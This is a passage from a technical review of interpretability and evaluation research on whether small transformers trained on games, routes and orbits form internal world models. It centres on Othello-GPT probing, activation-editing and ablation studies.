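Changing the objective helped much less on the shortest routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models for 30 passes over the data. Predicting eight turns ahead, with an extra term tying these predictions to the model's later activations, raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 but lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.285. The type of route seems to matter more than the objective, although the original random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model and trained on about 40 times as many tokens.

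Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All eight models are now several generations old.

### Searching for illegal moves

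Testing every continuation that a model allows requires a threshold for what counts as allowed. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by testing only whether the model ever makes an illegal move after a legal history. A model that never does is *sound*. It doesn't have to be *complete*, which would mean allowing every legal move.

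They trained 24 small chess models on six collections of games with four training objectives. An adversary then played White against each model and made only legal moves. Its strongest strategy was to choose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply:

next move = argmax over legal moves a of [ max over illegal replies b of M(b | history, a) ]

Here M is the model's predicted probability. The model always played its most likely reply, and the attack succeeded if that reply was illegal. Each model played from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from its training games. The table gives the success rates for models trained to predict the next token.

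| Training games | White plays random legal moves | White plays the model's preferred legal moves | White searches for illegal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 42% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 17% | 97% |
| 16 million human | 11% | 29% | about 39% |

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but none of the 24 models was sound.

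The model trained on human games seems the most reliable, but its reliability depended on familiar openings. Good players reach only a small fraction of possible chess positions, and a model that imitates them tends to stay within those positions. The search succeeded in 67% of games that began with 20 random legal moves and in 86% of games that began with 60.

An alternative objective trained the models to spread probability evenly over all legal moves. This teaches the rules more directly, but the final success rates for eliciting illegal moves were much higher. When White played the model's preferred moves, the model trained on 10 million random games replied illegally in 90% of games, compared with 17% under the original objective. Many of these models suddenly became unreliable when a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest in training.

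Balogh and Jelasity take this to suggest that the models lack an abstract representation of the board. A simpler explanation is also possible. Models of this design learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for later positions. A model could track the board well until it reaches those positions, then fail because their vectors are untrained.

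### Learning a new task from a few examples

Compression, distinction and adversarial tests all examine the task that the model was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed the *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model learns new tasks. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. It has five steps:

1. Propose a state that the model might use, such as the token's square.
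2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of labelled histories.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset.
4. Record its predictions for other histories.
5. Repeat with new random labels and compare the predictions across datasets.

If the model extrapolates from the state, two histories that end on the same square should always receive the same prediction, and histories that end on different squares should often receive different ones. This gives two measures:

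respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The researchers report both scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested several kinds of network on a row of five squares and on the board game Othello. They also compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on the same small tasks.

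| Network | Row: respects / distinguishes | Othello: respects / distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

Pretraining clearly helped the LSTM on the row, but results for the transformer were mixed. On Othello, pretraining did not help the transformer on either measure. Networks with better scores also did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging which colour has more pieces.

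Many of the errors reflected the networks' tendency to give similar predictions for different states with the same legal next moves, such as squares 1 and 2 on the shorter row. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole Othello board, its predicted boards were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves.

The networks may still be able to tell such states apart. On the row, they always predicted legal moves, which would be impossible if they permanently confused two squares that lead to different legal moves a few moves later. A transformer can look back over all the moves and work out the square when it needs it. Fine-tuning on a few examples may pick up the legal next moves more easily than the exact state.

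### Planets and the law of gravity

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They fine-tuned it on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions for similar states often differed.

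They also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

For a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different law in each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). With a comparison model that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together task-specific heuristics.

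The strange laws are good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when none fits well, so the laws aren't good evidence that the network computes the cosine of a cosine. Force is also a difficult target. A small planet's path around the sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer had little information about a quantity the law requires, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. This objection is weaker for the single solar system, where the model could have learned one mass for each planet.

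Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the training setup. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so neighbouring bins were unrelated before training. In the trained model, a linear probe on these vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates, so the model had only a rough map of space for calculating distances.

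Liu and colleagues trained new models on a simpler dataset of single planets. They used the coordinates without binning them, and added small random errors to past positions so that the models learned to recover from their own prediction errors. They then varied how many past positions the models could use.

With 100 positions, probes could recover the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but explained only about 90% of the variance in the force. With two positions, the result reversed, and probes explained about 99.9% of that variance. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position model Keplerian and the two-position model Newtonian. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions.

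Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration. A model with only two positions can't see enough of the orbit to continue an ellipse easily, so it has to work out the acceleration.

The same equation weakens the probe result, because it makes the acceleration nearly a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. We would therefore expect to find the acceleration in any accurate model of this kind. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their models, so we don't know whether the Newtonian ones would use the force on new tasks.

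Their results also suggest that a network could score low on that probe because it computes an ellipse once and uses it for every later position. Such a network has a compact shared description, but not the one the researchers proposed. Failing a test for Newton's state variables therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is a heuristic ensemble.

### An absent world model or an imperfect one

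A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound, but a model with a slightly faulty world model would be unsound too. An adversary can also make rare faults look common. Suppose a chess model replies illegally in one position in 1,000, at random, and White can choose among 30 moves on each of 60 turns. White then has 1,800 positions to choose from, and the probability that at least one of them produces an illegal reply is

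1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

The success rate of random legal moves is a better guide to how common the faults are, because it involves no search.

An illegal move also doesn't show that the model has lost track of the board. Balogh and Jelasity also let White choose the moves that most increased the error of a linear probe for the board. In the models trained on the largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read, so the models usually played moves that were illegal even on the board represented in their activations. This fits their finding that the probe and the move predictions rely on largely separate parts of the activations. The models have information about the board but seem to make little use of it when choosing moves.

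The pattern of a model's errors is more informative than their number. Suppose a history on the four-square row ends on square 1, and the model then allows left-left and rejects right-right. Both answers are wrong, but both would be right on square 2, so the model could have an accurate map but the wrong position. If it allows both left-left and right-right, no square makes both answers right. Researchers could apply the same check to the taxi models by testing whether one wrong intersection explains everything a model allows after an error.

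Failures after detours or random openings are ambiguous in the same way as failures on held-out blocks, because a model trained only on shortest routes may never have learned to update its position after leaving such a route. The random-walk model's success is more informative. It succeeded 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced, which would be very hard without some way of tracking its position.

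### What perfect outputs would prove

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model entirely by outputs. A model recovers the automaton if, after every history, it allows exactly the legal continuations. They prove that this is equivalent to allowing exactly the legal next moves after every history, so a sufficiently large lookup table would meet the definition.

A model can produce perfect outputs with a few rules instead of a table that lists every history. Such a table would be impossibly large for long histories. Even the four-square row has about 5.7 × 10²⁰ legal histories of 100 moves.

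A model can be sound by following one rule, without ever computing the token's position. If it plays "right" at the start and afterwards always reverses the last move, it will never make an illegal move on the row, and no adversary can force it to. This model fails the compression test, however, because it allows only "left" after "right" but only "right" after "right, right, left", although both histories end on square 1.

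Compression and distinction can't detect every set of rules. The rule network from the grid example is always right, so it would get perfect scores. These scores would prove that each answer depends only on the state, but not that different answers use the same representation of it.

The inductive bias probe goes further by adding new queries, but the rule network might pass it too. Fine-tuning could teach the network to read the token's square from the rules for illegal moves, as a linear probe can. The network would then extrapolate correctly on the new task, even though its original answers share nothing with each other.

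## The tests applied to an Othello-playing network

Researchers have applied many of these tests to one small network, and the results do not all support the same conclusion. The network predicts moves in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and one move can change discs in several directions.

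In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square of one move, and the network learns to predict the next token without seeing the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. When they removed from training every game that began on C5, one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%. The network had therefore not simply memorised games, but it could still have used local rules, because the lines of discs that make a move legal also occur in games with other openings.

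### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. The colour that "mine" refers to changes every move, and a linear probe for black and white can't correct for this. Linear probes trained on the relative labels were up to 99.6% accurate.

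A probe could get some squares right even if the network didn't represent the board, using only who last played there and how long ago. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with move summaries that are computed without determining which discs flip. It finds the strongest support for a world model when the probes use relative labels.

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe classified one disc as the other colour. They repeated the change at every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most likely moves, and counted the illegal moves the network included plus the legal moves it missed. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding a probe's direction to the residual stream.

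| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, all stages of the game | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

These averages imply a high consistency score. Both lists contain N moves, so every illegal move the network includes displaces a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the whole list was right after at least 94% of the edits. If we treat each possible move as a separate query, "Is this move legal?", a disc near the centre can affect the answer for up to 24 squares. But all these queries are about legality, so the edits don't show whether the network could use the board for anything else.

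Editing a single layer was often not enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, and Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. Editing several layers could change several copies of the board.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin had more success intervening at a single layer. After retraining the network on 5 million games, Baldwin replaced the entire residual stream at the last move with a vector calculated from the board of a different game. Across about 28,000 tests, the outputs matched the new board best when the replacement came after the fourth or fifth layer. The later layers could therefore compute most of the legal moves from little more than the board, although they could still attend to the earlier moves of the original game.

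Smaller edits sometimes changed squares they were not meant to change. In one case, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the network's representation, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, a legal move on the intended board. That low probability was correct for the board the probe decoded after the edit, so the network's prediction was still consistent with its representation.

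Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy of the board in the network. They removed the directions that a probe uses to read each square after the sixth layer, then trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they interpret as proof that the representation is unique. The 33% is oddly low, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. They may have averaged accuracy over the three states, or the new probe may have fitted badly. The test also covers only linear copies at one layer, so it makes a second copy less likely but doesn't rule one out.

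### Neurons that match patterns

In 2024, another group of researchers tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules of thumb for both, but they could not rule out that it also uses a short algorithm.

One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess, because the player may well have trapped B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. If B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player, the guess is wrong and later layers have to correct it. The estimate for a square often rose and fell from layer to layer, as we would expect if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

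The researchers counted 1,036 board patterns relevant to legal moves, such as an empty G1 with an opposing disc on F2 and the player's own disc on E3. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. A score of 1 would mean that the neuron is active on every board with one of its patterns and on no others. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns.

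That percentage probably understates the coverage. Counting every possible line on all 64 squares gives 1,036 patterns, but 76 of these are for moves to the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start. If the neurons cover none of those 76, they cover about 81% of the other 960.

Ablating pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average change of 0.03 points for other squares. If ten moves are legal, each should have a probability of 10%, so a single neuron provides only a small part of a move's support. In the last layer, ablation instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15 points. Training on random games rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves, so these neurons may reduce the scores of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly.

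Singh and colleagues ran a better-controlled version. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Then, for each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and zeroed the neurons that respond to the first. They compared positions where only the first pattern was present with positions where only the second was. For squares outside the middle 4-by-4 block, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of positions with the second.

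This is good evidence that the network checks the same move with partly separate rules, depending on why the move is legal. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in most positions, so the network must also have other ways of recognising that it is legal.

The evidence about how the network computes the board is weaker. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* suggests that attention heads roughly copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. The author also tested whether neurons that match simple flipping rules determine which discs change colour. Keeping only the neurons whose rules applied, and fixing the rest at their averages, worked no better than fixing all of them, except in later layers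 where many neurons stayed active. The author considers this mild evidence against the rule-based account, but tested only one family of rules and says the code may contain a bug.

### Computing the board and using it

How a network computes a variable is separate from how it uses that variable. In an Othello-playing network, some local rules may write the state of each square into the residual stream, and others may read it to decide which moves are legal. Such a network is not a pure heuristic ensemble by the definition used here, because its legal-move rules share a description of the board.

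For example, the rule network for the token on the three-by-three grid could have its four column-query rules write their result to one variable, x, and then calculate the column, the distance and the legal moves from x and a similar variable y. The network would never add or subtract moves, but changing x from 1 to 2 would still change all three answers correctly.

Deleting a rule should have different effects in the two sets. If we delete the rule for "right-right, then left", all three queries can fail, but only when the list of moves contains that pattern. If we delete a rule that reads x to decide whether "right" is legal, only the legal-moves query fails.

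The same distinction between rules that write a state and rules that read it applies to Othello. A rule that writes the state of F2 should affect every move that depends on F2, but only after certain sequences of moves, whereas a rule that reads F2 to check whether G1 is legal should affect only G1. The ablations of pattern neurons removed rules that read the board, so we would expect damage to only a few moves whether or not the network has a shared board. The ablations are therefore evidence about how the network uses the board, but they provide little evidence about whether the board is shared.

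Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the board as read by the probes instead of the true board, and these worked about as well. This is consistent with the neurons reading the shared representation. But the probes are more than 99% accurate, so the two kinds of tree could hardly differ. The edits are better evidence because they make the represented board differ from the true one.

The network may also sometimes find legal moves without first computing the board state. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often towards the end. The pattern persisted when the probe had to be correct only on the squares that make each move legal.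 Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule such as "this square is empty and has discs around it" often works.

Edits still changed the moves correctly in the second half of the game, so the network was still using the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits, or that early layers produce a quick prediction that later layers refine using the board.

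### Is a parallel algorithm just many local checks?

Some critics of the 2024 interpretation argue that the rules may together implement an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and directions, making a small check each time. If a computer made all the checks at once, an observer would see many local operations and no loop.

In the theory of logic circuits, a family of circuits is *uniform* if one program can generate all of them. By analogy, a long list of rules could count as an algorithm if a short description generates the list. The legal-move patterns meet this standard because they all come from one template: an empty square, then one to six opposing discs in a straight line, then one of the player's own discs.

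The 2024 researchers reply that a short algorithm for computing the board would be hard to fit into eight layers. The obvious method updates the board after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps. The network also can't easily build on boards it has already computed. If it completes the board for move 20 in the sixth layer, the computation for move 21 can't read that board until the seventh layer, which is too late to complete its own board in the sixth. The network therefore has to work from partly computed information, and rough rules that later layers correct may be close to the best it can do.

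This is a plausible reason for the network to use rough rules, but if a network of this depth needs them to compute any board at all, finding them isn't evidence against a shared board. The critics' argument works better for the neurons that check legal moves than for those that compute the board, because the rule about A4, B4 and C4 is sometimes wrong and so isn't a copy of the exact rule for flipping discs.

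Researchers could test the critics' argument more easily by comparing the network's rules for different squares. A network that had learned one template should use matching rules for equivalent lines all over the board, while one with a loose collection of heuristics might check some lines thoroughly and others hardly at all.

### Changing the rules of the game

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each transformer on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and players may move next to any disc of their own. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards, and a network might represent the board separately for each game.

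The researchers found the directions for each square using one game, then used them to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits along the second game's own directions. This transfer between sets of rules favours a shared board representation. The result for the game with disappearing discs is more informative, because the directions for the two games were only moderately similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.67, compared with 0.95 for the other variant). However, the edits covered all eight layers, so they could have changed more than one copy of the board representation.

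A small chain of components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which flipping rule the network applied. Ablating it lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. A degradation curve for overall accuracy would barely have shown this mechanism's effect.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, changed the rules in a different way and got a less favourable result. They trained the same kind of transformer separately on standard Othello and three simpler games. In one, players may move next to any disc of their own; in another, discs never flip; and the third combines both changes. Probes could read the board well in every case, but each simplification made edits less effective.

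The failure in the game with the standard placement rule but no flips is easy to explain. Every game fills the same checkerboard, so the square alone determines a disc's colour. The network therefore does not need to track colours, and an edit that changes one creates a board that no game contains. The result for the game with easier placement but normal flipping is more surprising. Its legal moves still depend on the full board, yet edits along the probes' directions already worked much less well.

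The networks may still have a usable board despite these weak edits. But Brodjian and colleagues kept the architecture and training the same, so the rules must have caused the difference. They suggest that a network compresses its history into a board only when doing so helps it predict moves. Standard Othello may be an unusually favourable case, since each move flips 2.2 discs on average, compared with 0.27 in the game with easier placement.

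The test results also depend on the number of layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board even in a network with one layer. According to Brodjian and colleagues, edits can be ineffective in such shallow networks even when probes are accurate.

### Results test by test

The choice of training games affects the results of the output-only tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on random Othello games passed the coherence tests of a 2024 study, while one trained on championship games failed. The second model could have failed because championship players avoid many legal positions or because it had far fewer games to train on. Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random training games.

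The table lists the main results for standard Othello. "Not run" means that no published result seems to exist as of October 2026.

| Test | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Up to 99.6% of squares correct | Neither account |
| Fan-out and consistency after an edit | Whole list of legal moves correct after at least 94% of edits | A shared board |
| Search for a second copy | New linear probe at 33% after removal of the first probe's directions | A shared board, weakly |
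| Transfer between sets of rules | Edits work nearly as well with the other game's directions | A shared board |
| Transfer between moves | Not run | – |
| Targeted ablation | Damage concentrated on one move and one reason for its legality | Local rules for reading the board |
| Degradation curve with random removal | Not run | – |
| Interactions between components | Not run | – |
| Ablation with the board held fixed | Not run | – |
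| Held-out opening | 0.02% illegal moves | Neither account |
| Held-out cases that mislead local rules | Not run | – |
| Coherence of outputs | Passed after random games, failed after championship games | Tracking of the board after random games |
| New tasks after fine-tuning | Pretraining did not help the transformer | Against a readily reusable board |
| Adversarial search for illegal moves | Not run on this network, only on chess models | – |

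The result on new tasks conflicts most clearly with the result of the edits. The network seems to use the board to find legal moves, but it does not readily use it to learn other tasks. Fine-tuning may be a poor way to access the network's representation of the board, or that representation may take a form that suits only the original task.

One of the missing tests, for transfer between moves, would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a position in which G1 is legal only because of the discs on F2 and E3, and find the smallest change in the activations that makes the network treat G1 as illegal. If the change acts on a shared record of either disc, the network's predictions for other moves that depend on that disc should change too.

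The other test would hold the network's representation of the board fixed. Researchers could ablate neurons that help compute the state of F2, restore the original reading of F2 in a middle layer, and check whether this recovers the moves lost to the ablation. They could repeat this late in the game, when the network sometimes finds legal moves before it has finished computing the board state. If restoring F2 recovers the moves in the middle of the game but not near the end, the network probably relies on shortcuts late in the game.
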